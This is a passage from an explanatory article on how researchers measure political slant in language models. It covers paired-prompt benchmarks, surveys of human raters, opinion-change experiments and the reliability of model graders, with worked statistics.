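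The disagreement over how a model should treat Islam and Christianity is about values. A possible reason for a model to be more careful about Islam is to avoid adding to hostility towards Muslims, who are a small minority in the United States. Some people would defend that extra care, while others would call it the double standard that the benchmark should detect. The grading instructions fit the second view because they direct the grader to look for asymmetry and contain no exception for minority status.

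The pairing of systemic racism with rugged individualism is much harder to defend. People on the left argue that systemic racism exists but do not think it is good, yet some prompts ask the model to describe it as good. A sensible model would refuse to praise systemic racism but might praise rugged individualism. Under the instructions, criticizing the left-coded subject freely counts as bias towards the right, so the grader could label this model right-leaning for condemning racism.

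Other pairs avoid most of these difficulties. Regulation and deregulation, for example, are close to opposite positions on one question. Publishing a score for each pair would let readers ignore the pairs they reject.

Control pairs would also help, but the 50 pairs include none. A researcher could make the same requests about two subjects with similar politics, such as Reagan and another Republican president. If the grader gave these control pairs an average bias score of 0.9 and the opposed pairs 1.2, only the extra 0.3 would be evidence of political bias, because the rest appears even when the two subjects are on the same side. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory similarly subtracted the gap between repeated answers given in the same setting.

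### When the evidence is unequal

Paired prompts take equal treatment as the standard, so they are open to the objection about false balance. The objection is weaker for persuasive essays, which are meant to be advocacy. Lawyers can write good briefs for weak cases, so it is reasonable to expect a model to make a similar effort for both sides. But some of Anthropic's prompts ask what research supports a position, and one of the benchmark's templates asks for evidence that a subject is good or bad. If one side had thirty sound studies and the other had three, honest answers to the two prompts would differ in strength. Anthropic's grader looks for similar strength of evidence, so an honest model could fail.

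The Center for AI Safety's taxonomy does not resolve the problem because it classifies both applying stricter scrutiny to one side's claims and giving equal weight to unequal arguments as bias. To tell which bias applies, the grader has to judge which arguments are stronger, and paired prompts were supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

The helpfulness instructions could reward inaccurate answers. An answer without specific evidence can score at most 1, and heavy hedging also lowers the score. The grader should look for verifiable evidence but does not have to check whether it is true. An answer with an invented statistic could therefore score higher than one that honestly states that no good evidence exists.

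Researchers can reduce these problems by reporting advocacy tasks separately from questions about evidence. Equal quality is a fair standard for advocacy. For questions about evidence, experts could first write an answer for each side. Researchers would then measure how much larger the gap is between the model's answers than between the experts' answers.

### Slant that both answers share

A model can pass every such test and still favour one side in its default answers, as it would if tenants and landlords both received Answer A. The tests compare essays whose direction the user has chosen, such as the case for rent control, so the model only has to argue well. They do not test how the model chooses what to include, how much space to give each point and which claims to state as fact when a user asks for an explanation.

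The benchmark's researchers also measured overt political preferences by making models choose between US policy proposals from a set of 136. On the resulting axis, Joe Biden scored −9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0, though both were rated 90% even-handed. Grok 4.3 had the lowest even-handedness, at 53%, but was the closest of the three to zero, at +3.0. These positions are rough, because a language model simulated the politicians' choices and the tested models could answer only "A" or "B". Still, they suggest that even-handedness and political leaning are separate properties.

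Part of the researchers' training method could be adapted to measure default answers. For each of about 500 topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a neutral "Tell me about" request twice, once with a covert left-wing spin and once with a covert right-wing one. During training, a grader scored the Qwen model's answers against these two versions on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as balanced. On a topic such as rent control, an answer like Answer A would probably score above 3.

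The midpoint depends on which model writes the two spun versions. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, the left-wing and right-wing versions were indistinguishable or only faintly different on 55% of topics, while Gemini's were clearly different on 94%.

Paired prompts also determine which sides a test includes. Suppose the essays for expanding and ending rent control are equally long, well sourced and confident, but neither mentions exempting new buildings, giving housing vouchers to poorer tenants, or the interests of people still looking for a flat. A grader that compares the essays will find them even-handed because both leave out the same things. US coverage before the Gulf War left out negotiation in the same way. The taxonomy lists omission and cherry-picking, but a grader that sees only the two essays would have to supply the missing points from its own knowledge.

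Adding more pairs only partly solves the problem. Covering every pairing of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties would take 28 pairs for each topic, and the test would still leave out any view that no party holds. Evaluators need a reference list to find what all the answers omit.

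## Asking readers: ratings of balance and effects on opinion

Researchers can also show a model's answers to people and ask which side, if any, the answers favour. This applies the standard of perceived neutrality directly. Readers take in the order, tone and wording of an answer together, so researchers don't have to list rhetorical techniques beforehand. But readers can't report a slant they don't notice, so some researchers instead measure whether people's opinions change after they read an answer or talk with a model.

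### Choosing the raters and the question

A sample of US adults shows how the American public sees an answer. Three housing economists would probably catch more errors and omissions in an answer about rent control, but their opinion would be weak evidence of how the public sees it.

The raters' politics can change the result too. Suppose that on a scale from −1 (favours the Democrats) to +1 (favours the Republicans), Republican raters give a model an average of −0.4 and Democratic raters give it −0.1. With equal numbers of each, the model scores −0.25. If 70% of the raters are Democrats, it scores −0.19, although nobody's opinion has changed. Researchers can recruit equal numbers from each party or weight the groups. They should also publish each party's average so that others can recalculate the score for a different mix.

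Raters usually work blind, without knowing which model wrote an answer. If they know that an answer came from Grok, their opinion of Elon Musk may affect their rating. To keep raters blind, researchers have to remove company names and any formatting that could identify the model. Ratings of labelled answers reflect opinions of the brand as well as the text, but they are still useful to a company that wants to know how people see its product.

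Researchers also have to decide whether raters see one answer or two. Raters who see one answer compare it with their own idea of neutral, and one person's "slightly biased" may be another's "very biased". In a side-by-side rating, each rater applies the same personal scale to both answers, so much of this variation cancels out. Raters may also see an argument in the second answer that the first one left out. But a comparison shows only which answer leans further.

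The wording of the question determines what the ratings mean. If raters say which of two answers is more biased, an answer that leans left and one that leans equally far right should be chosen about equally often, so researchers who want to know the direction of the bias have to ask for it. Asking which answer is better is even less useful for measuring slant, because people may prefer the one they agree with. Chatbots that collect a thumbs up or down have the same problem. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that a like does not show whether the user was reacting to slant.

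### What 10,007 Americans saw

In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship, tariffs and the death penalty. They then showed Americans pairs of anonymous answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or 18 per person and about 250 for each combination of model and topic.

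Grimmer told Fox Business that raters said which of two answers was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers could therefore calculate how often people saw bias in a model's answers and in which direction. They scored each model by averaging its ratings.

OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, where a negative number means a slant towards the Democrats. Raters saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and raters saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21.

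Studies should report the full breakdown of ratings alongside the average, as they should for a net stance. If a Democratic slant counts as −1, no slant as 0 and a Republican slant as +1, an average of −0.17 could mean that 17% of ratings indicated a Democratic slant and the rest indicated none, or that 50% indicated a Democratic slant and 33% a Republican one.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant and found it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats found it in those of seven. These counts apparently include very small leans, because Harrison also reports that the averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. OpenAI's models had the largest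 perceived slant, four times that of Google's, followed by those of Musk's company xAI.

The models' order changed within months. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round of ratings, covering the major models available by late summer 2025, in which Grok scored furthest to the left and only Gemini was close to neutral. Democrats now saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models shown. The ratings therefore apply to particular versions of each model, and Harrison reports that surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat regularly. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which develops its own models.

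All the raters were American, so their sense of the middle is an American one.

#### The effect of asking for neutrality

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Raters saw less slant in the new answers, and the Polarization Research Lab reports that the effect was strongest among Republicans. Raters also judged the new answers to be better and said they were more likely to trust them.

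The instruction made the models use words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides" more often. Gemini's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the added arguments and how much from the cautious wording. A researcher could test this by adding the sentence "This is a complex issue that calls for careful consideration" to Answer A, which has 30 words for rent control and 105 against. The selection and emphasis would stay the same. If raters then called the answer more neutral, they would be responding partly to wording that signals balance, and a company could improve its score without improving its answers. This comparison would take little effort and would make the effect of the neutrality instruction much easier to interpret.

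Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers judged unslanted than to answers that favoured their own side. He concludes that Americans on the whole don't want a model that echoes their views. But if the same people rated both quality and slant, another possible explanation is that people are less inclined to look for bias in an answer they like.

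### Turning comparisons into scores

When raters only choose between two answers, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model to convert the choices into scores. Each language model $i$ gets a score $\beta_i$. The probability that a rater chooses $i$ over $j$ as the more left-leaning is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

Suppose 100 raters compare models X and Y and 75 of them say X leans further left. Another 100 compare Y and Z, and 60 choose Y. The odds are 3 to 1 for X over Y and 1.5 to 1 for Y over Z. If Z gets a score of 0, Y gets $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ and X gets $\ln(1.5 \times 3) = 1.50$. The scores predict odds of 4.5 to 1 for X over Z, so about 82 of every 100 raters should choose X.

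Researchers can test that prediction. If only 70 choose X over Z, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, so the software finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. A large misfit suggests that raters are not using a single scale. They might find X further left than Y on abortion but further right on taxes, in which case each topic needs its own scores.

The main advantage is that nobody has to compare every pair. With 24 models there are 276 pairs, but the formula can place two models on the same scale without a direct comparison if each has been compared with a third.

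But Bradley–Terry scores have no zero point. Adding 1 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so X, Y and Z could all lean left, or all lean right with X the mildest. To locate neutral, researchers can ask another question, such as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's about whether either answer is biased, or include a human-written answer that people from both parties have accepted as fair and set its score to zero. The basic formula also doesn't allow ties, so "neither is biased" requires an extended version of the model or a separate count.

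### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post tried a quicker method with six current models. It adapted its questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth research, turned off personal settings and asked for 30-word answers, according to *Nagy chatbot-teszt* in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság. Journalists then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

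| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (from the right-wing platform Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Grok gave such answers more often than any other model, including on transgender rights, but it gave more answers with only left-leaning arguments than with only right-leaning ones.

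The percentages are consistent with a list of 30 questions. On a list that short, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek would differ by three answers, and Claude and Grok by one, so these smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to dismiss for that reason, and the earlier survey also found OpenAI's models among the most slanted and Google's the least.

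#### What fits into 30 words

The length limit makes omission almost unavoidable. The case for rent control in Answer A takes 30 words and contains two considerations, so a whole answer of that length has room for about one consideration from each side, or two from the same side. A model that would normally give four arguments for one side and three for the other has to drop about five of them. If it opens with a verdict, the remaining words will probably support that verdict.

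The 80% figure therefore does not estimate how often GPT-5.5 gives one side of an issue in ordinary use, where few people limit answers to 30 words. A researcher could find out how much of the result came from the limit by putting the same questions to the same models without it and having the same journalists label the answers.

Results from paired prompts are a further reason for caution. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on even-handedness when the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's test, but they are 73 points apart here, where the prompts did not say which side to take.

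#### What "both" leaves out

The label "both" records that each side appears, but not in what proportion. Answers A and B on rent control would each get this label, and so would an answer that spent 25 words on one side and five on the other. A model could also mention both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy. Gemini's 93% therefore shows that it rarely leaves a side out completely, but not that it treats the two sides similarly.

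The label "both" is also not always the better one. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. Its answer was the most balanced by the Post's measure, but many readers, including many conservatives, would have preferred one that argued only against conquest. The Decoder similarly objects that on some of the topics a right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus or with human rights. Leaving out questions that do not really divide the public would make the percentages more meaningful.

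### Why readers disagree

Two people can read the same text and see opposite slants in it. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students at Stanford the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre in two Beirut refugee camps. Each group thought the reports were biased against its side. In the hostile media effect, as psychologists now call it, people with strong views tend to see neutral coverage as hostile to their side, possibly because they think some of the other side's points are false and not worth airing.

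This effect could explain why Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats in the 2025 survey. It can't explain why Democrats also saw left-wing slant, because the effect would have led them to see the answers as too Republican. The survey's strongest evidence is that respondents from both parties agreed on the direction of the slant. Its size is less certain, because respondents from either party may have exaggerated or overlooked some of it.

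Raters may also say things they don't believe. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) warns that some people do this "to send a partisan message". Someone who has heard that chatbots are "woke" might call every answer left-wing without reading it. Researchers can catch some of these raters by including an answer that plainly favours the right and checking who calls it left-wing. They could also pay raters for correctly predicting how members of the other party judged an answer, which gives raters a reason to read it carefully.

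Disagreement is common even among trained annotators. Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, had experts label 3,700 sentences from news articles as biased or not. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement that would occur if people assigned the labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.40, compared with 0.21 for crowdsourced workers in an earlier dataset.

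If raters use two labels equally often, two random labels will differ half the time, so $D_e$ is 0.5. An alpha of 0.40 then corresponds to $D_o = 0.30$, which means that two experts give the same label 70% of the time. An alpha of 0.21 corresponds to about 60% agreement, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These annotators judged single sentences, mostly by their wording. Judging a whole answer involves more considerations, so there is little reason to expect much better agreement.

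Low agreement between individuals does not make an average useless. Under a standard formula, if single ratings have a reliability $r$, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and 250 ratings, the reliability is 0.98, so a second group of 250 similar people would put the answers in almost the same order. A survey with thousands of raters can therefore produce stable scores even if the raters often disagree. With only three raters, the reliability would be 0.43, and a different three could easily change the study's conclusions.

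Averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. If all 250 people overlook the same thing, their average will be very stable but still won't reflect it.

### Arguments that readers do not miss

Omission is the kind of slant that all readers are most likely to overlook. They can see a loaded word on the page and react to it, but they will notice a missing argument only if they think of it themselves. Someone who has never considered that rent control gives tenants more bargaining power will not notice that Answer A leaves this out.

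A classic experiment shows that people can be bad at noticing what is missing. For *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people got a version without several of the main branches, such as problems with the ignition. They should have added the probability of the missing branches to the branch for all other problems, but even car mechanics added only a small part of it.

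The death-penalty answers in the 2025 survey don't clearly show that readers can do better. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition "promotes fairness", and raters saw the answer as left-leaning. Harrison points out that it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. But the answer also said outright that the death penalty should be abolished, so raters could have judged it left-wing from that verdict alone.

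Researchers can separate the two explanations by making the omission themselves. They could delete one of the benefits from Answer B and lengthen the others so that each side keeps its 65 words. One group of raters would see the original and another would see the edited version. If 30% of the first group and 31% of the second call the answer slanted, the raters barely detect this omission, and a favourable rating from them is weak evidence that an answer selects its points fairly. If the second figure is 50% instead, their ratings are stronger evidence. Researchers could repeat the test with a loaded word or a missing piece of evidence to find out which kinds of slant their raters can detect.

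Side-by-side ratings help raters notice an omission if the other answer supplies the missing argument, but models often leave out the same things. Giving raters a list of relevant considerations before they read would also make omissions easier to spot, but the raters would no longer be judging as ordinary readers do, and whoever wrote the list would influence the result.

### Measuring changes of opinion

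A randomised experiment avoids the problem because nobody has to notice the slant. Researchers randomly assign people to different texts or models, then ask their opinions on the issue. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance variation, so a later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to what people read.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others got suggestions from a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts. People who had used the assistant leaned towards its side in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Many had not noticed that the suggestions were one-sided, so asking them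 to rate the assistant would have missed much of the effect.

The effect might be weaker, however, for people who only read an explanation. People who accept a writing suggestion make it part of their own text, and they may then adjust their opinion to match what they wrote.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) comes closer to ordinary use. A team led by Jillian Fisher, who also led the work arguing that neutrality is impossible, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss US political topics with a chatbot before making decisions. In one task, participants gave opinions on subjects that few people know much about, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. In the other, they acted as mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

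Each participant talked with one of three versions of ChatGPT: a base model, a liberal one or a conservative one. The University of Washington reports that members of both parties who talked with a biased version were more likely to lean in its direction than those who talked with the base model, even when the bias favored the opposite party. In the budget task, the conservative version tended to steer the conversation away from education and welfare and towards veterans and safety, which is more a change of emphasis than an argument.

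These versions were much more partisan than the models people normally use, because the researchers had told them to take a side. The experiment shows that a strong slant can change decisions, but not that default answers do.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a chatbot influences opinions, using a survey experiment in which people discussed policy questions with one. The researchers registered their design and analysis before collecting the data, which stops anyone from searching through many opinion questions afterwards and reporting only those where opinions changed. Experiments on slant can easily include 20 opinion questions, and at the usual 5% threshold, on average one of them will appear to show a change by chance.

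#### How many people a subtle slant requires

Small differences in framing need far more participants than openly partisan chatbots do. Let $d$ be the difference between two groups' average opinions, divided by the standard deviation of opinions. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. A large shift of $d = 0.5$ requires about 64 people per group, and a small one of $d = 0.1$ requires about 1,600.

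With 299 people divided among three chatbots, each group has about 100, enough to reliably detect a shift of about 0.4. That is adequate for chatbots instructed to be partisan. If the same number of people had read either Answer A or Answer B, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the framing. A null result from a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model's default answers are harmless.

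Opinions on familiar subjects are also harder to move. Most Americans have made up their minds about abortion, so a slanted answer might not change their views on it but might clearly change their views on a local zoning question. If an experiment finds no shift in opinion, the text may still be slanted, because readers may have resisted it.

### Balanced text also changes minds

A change in readers' opinions does not show that an answer is slanted, because people also change their minds when they learn something. An accurate answer with good arguments on both sides may change their opinions more than clumsy propaganda would. Comparing people who read a model's answer with people who read nothing measures the combined effect of the information and the framing.

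A better experiment includes a balanced text for comparison. In a hypothetical example, four large groups each read one text and then rate their support for rent control from 0 to 100.

| Text | Average support |
|---|---|
| An article on an unrelated subject | 55 |
| Answer B, with 65 words for each side | 51 |
| Answer A, with 105 words against and 30 for | 46 |
| The reverse of Answer A, with 105 words for and 30 against | 57 |

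Compared with the unrelated article, Answer A lowers support by nine points. Answer B lowers it by four, perhaps because more people had already heard the arguments for rent control than those against it. The other five points come from differences in what the two answers include, stress and state as fact. Without Answer B, all nine points would have looked like the result of slant. The 11-point gap between Answer A and its reverse suggests how far a writer could move readers by choosing one lopsided version over the other.

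Using Answer B as the comparison means accepting equal space as the standard. Someone who considers Answer B falsely balanced could say that readers of Answer A ended up closer to the truth. Researchers could instead compare a model's effect on opinion with the effect of a weekend spent reading prepared materials and discussing them with others who disagree, though someone would have to choose those materials too.

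Researchers can test part of this dispute by asking participants factual questions as well as their opinions, for example what happened to rental housing in San Francisco after 1994 and how many tenants stayed in their homes. If Answer A makes people more accurate about rental housing but less accurate about tenants, it has misled them by omission, whatever they now think of rent control. If it makes them more accurate about both and they still become less supportive of rent control, the researcher has to decide whether the change is bias or learning.

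## Using language models as graders

Surveying thousands of readers costs too much to repeat for every new model, so many researchers and developers use a language model as the grader instead. It can apply the same written instructions to thousands of answers. But because the grader is also a language model, it may share the biases of the answers it scores.

### Building a grader

The grader's instructions set out the criteria and the meaning of each point on the scale. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes for its paired-prompt test, sets different criteria for different tasks. The grader compares persuasive essays on evidence and persuasiveness, and explanations on completeness, clarity and accuracy. It then judges that the first answer is better, that the second is better, or that they are similarly helpful, and only the last judgment counts as even-handed.

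The grader therefore already records which answer in a failed pair was better, although the published score leaves this out.

A grader can write its score as text, or the researcher can read the probability the grader assigns to each possible score. To measure how much an answer hedges, Anthropic uses a scale from 1 (a direct argument) to 5 (so much hedging that the position is hard to make out). It adds the probabilities of 4 and 5, and counts the answer as presenting opposing perspectives if the sum is over 50%. Suppose the grader assigns 40% to a score of 3, 30% to 4 and 25% to 5. A written score would probably be 3, but the probabilities of 4 and 5 add up to 55%, so the answer counts as presenting opposing perspectives.

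Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, so when Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, GPT-5 had to write out its choices instead. Anthropic then lowered Claude's cut-off for opposing perspectives from 0.5 to 0.1 so that the two graders would agree more. Their agreement on that measure is therefore less impressive than it would be with a cut-off fixed in advance.

Small details of the instructions can also change a grader's scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies three: the order of the scoring rules, the labels for the scores, and the score attached to the sample answer that some graders see as a reference. Researchers can score a sample of outputs under several versions of the instructions to see how much the results depend on these details.

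The last step is to calibrate the grader against human labels, as with a stance classifier. Researchers who revise the grader's instructions to fit those labels need a fresh labeled sample for the final check, because the revised instructions will perform better on the first sample than on new answers.

### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI built its October 2025 test from about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts: liberal charged, liberal neutral, neutral, conservative neutral and conservative charged. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal prompt includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

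The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias.

| Axis | What counts as bias |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their phrase in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the political stance in the prompt |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate |
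| Political refusals | Declining a political request without a valid reason |

OpenAI's grader scores each axis, then gives a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI published only a simplified version of the grader's instructions, which does not explain how to combine the axis scores. Answer A on rent control would do poorly mainly on asymmetric coverage, but the published instructions do not show how much that would raise its final score.

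The team tested GPT-4o, o3 and two GPT-5 models. The worst scores for the older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The 30% reduction for the GPT-5 models is relative to these two. All the models showed little bias on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Most of the bias consisted of personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. This could reflect the models' politics, or the liberal prompts may have been more strongly worded. The 0-to-1 score can't show which explanation is right, because it measures how biased an answer is but not the direction of the bias.

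A model's distance from OpenAI's reference answers would be more informative than its distance from zero, since the reference answers do not score zero either. The test leaves out web search and covers only US English, although OpenAI says early results suggest that the five axes also apply in other regions. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* points out that the company conducted the evaluation itself. The scores do not apply to the newer models OpenAI has since released.

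#### What the 0.01% estimate hides

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses to every kind of request, such as those for recipes and computer code. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries and partly to the model's robustness, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

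Suppose that at most 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses are biased, and that all the biased ones are about politics. If 1% of all responses are political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased. If only 0.1% are political, up to 10% of them could be. Someone who asks about an election needs to know the rate of bias among political responses, which OpenAI did not publish.

The estimate also depends on the grader's mistakes. A result this low means the grader rarely flags an unbiased response, since even one false alarm per 10,000 would account for the whole 0.01%. But it doesn't show how many biased responses the grader misses. If the grader catches only one in five, the true rate could be five times higher. The cut-off for "signs" of bias matters too, and it has to be above zero for the reference answers to pass.

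The 80% figure for GPT-5.5 in the Washington Post test does not contradict OpenAI's estimate, because every question in that test was political and the model was newer.

### How often graders agree

Anthropic compared its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two other models on answers to 250 prompts. Sonnet's grades for whether a pair of answers was even-handed matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar task agreed with each other 85% of the time.

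These percentages look high partly because most pairs pass. Two graders that passed nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in much the same way as Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose both graders pass 94% of pairs. By chance they would both pass a pair 88.4% of the time and both fail it 0.4% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.887. Raw agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of only (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. Out of 100 pairs, each grader fails six, but they both fail only two of them.

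The 94% is an assumption. Anthropic published higher kappas, 0.55 between Sonnet and GPT-5 and 0.76 between Sonnet and Opus. The sample probably included more failures than the example, because the six models' average pass rate in the main test was 89.5%.

| Share of pairs that both graders pass | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if they agree on 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.75 |
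| 89.5% | 81% | 0.57 |
| 94% | 89% | 0.29 |

The formula gives almost the published figure at 89.5%. It implies that when one grader failed a pair, the other failed it only about 60% of the time. For the newest models, which pass about 98% of pairs, chance agreement would be about 96%, so the raw agreement percentage would be almost uninformative.

Anthropic recognises the imbalance and recommends comparing the graders with people instead. But people also agree partly by chance. Their 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.17 if they passed 90% of pairs, and 0.64 if they passed 70%. People with different politics may also disagree because they notice different things. Higher agreement between models could mean that they apply the instructions more carefully or that they have the same leanings.

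The overall scores that Sonnet and GPT-5 gave each model agreed fairly strongly, with correlations of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals. With only six models, however, one unusual result can change a correlation considerably.

#### Why the graders diverged on Llama 4

Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about the even-handedness of Llama 4. Anthropic examined the answers by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked, for example by saying only that the issue is complex and that people have different views. In others, both answers were helpful, but one had deeper arguments, more evidence or a better structure.

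Both graders had the same instructions but applied different standards, which the wording allowed. Claude's standard was closer to Anthropic's definition of even-handedness, which requires similar depth and evidence. Under GPT-5's standard, a model could improve its score by giving vague answers to requests from one side. Including an example of each kind of pair in the instructions might have prevented some of the disagreement.

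### Should a model grade its own family?

Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers in Anthropic's test, and GPT-5 thinking graded its own in OpenAI's. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* lists self-preference among the known faults of model graders. A grader can be unsuitable even if it doesn't deliberately favour its own answers. If a company trains a model to treat "undocumented migrants" as the neutral term, the model will tend to use that term in its answers and will not mark it as slanted when grading.

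Academic studies have the same problem. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models and used three of them to grade the free-text answers.

One remedy is to add graders from other companies. The Princeton CITP audit of ChatGPT used one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Researchers can then compare the graders' scores for signs of favouritism. Suppose company X's grader scores X's model five points above Y's model, while Y's grader scores X's model one point below Y's. The six-point difference could be the combined favouritism of the two graders, but it could also come from different standards, like those that led Claude and GPT-5 to grade Llama 4 differently. A third grader from an unrelated company would help distinguish between these explanations.

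Anthropic's own results contain some evidence against strong favouritism, because Sonnet gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than either Claude model.

Publishing the grading instructions also helps, because outsiders can rerun the test with a different grader. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, and the Center for AI Safety used them in its own comparison. But a developer can train a model on published criteria until it scores well.

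Checking a model's grades against human judgments is the strongest safeguard, but these checks are often small. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) combined several safeguards in a study of international conflicts. The study gave seven open-weight models 5,600 pairs of legal scenarios in which two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and target. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the difference between the answers in each pair from 0 to 15. It scored each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and none of the tested models came from its developer, Anthropic.

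A second grader, GLM-4.7, scored the same pairs 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on average, which is a large gap given that Claude's averages for contested countries ranged from about 3 to 5. But the two graders ranked the models in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93), so the ranking is much more trustworthy than any single score.

Abboud and colleagues also had the graders rescore some pairs with the country names hidden, which hardly changed Claude's scores. This is good evidence that Claude was not simply reacting to the names. But the method does not work for most domestic disputes, such as those over rent control, because the content of an argument reveals which side it supports.

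Two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the graders' results. Their kappa with each other was 0.75, and Claude's kappa with them was 0.50. Half the pairs were chosen to be difficult and the rest were chosen at random. On the random half, the two people's kappa with each other was 0.81 and Claude's with them was 0.69. Claude therefore agreed with them fairly well on typical pairs and less well on difficult ones, though 25 pairs of each kind is a small sample.

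### When graders agree and are still wrong

Graders from different companies may still miss the same framing because they are trained on much of the same text. The Decoder suggests that Grok's left-leaning answers may come from training on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. If most of that text states the harms of rent control as facts and attributes the benefits to "supporters", several graders could treat Answer A's wording as normal.

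Graders that miss the same slanted answers agree more often without being more accurate. Suppose two graders each detect 80% of slanted answers. They will agree on 68% of those answers if their misses are unrelated, and on all of them if their misses are identical. Adding a third, similar grader and taking a majority vote would raise detection to about 90% in the first case but leave it at 80% in the second.

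#### A balanced text that scored left of centre

In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), the graders agreed closely, but the result is doubtful. Khetan and Khetan chose Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as graders because the models themselves had scored differently in early tests. The graders rated texts on ten political values, and the ratings produced a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Kappa between graders ranged from 0.84 to 0.91.

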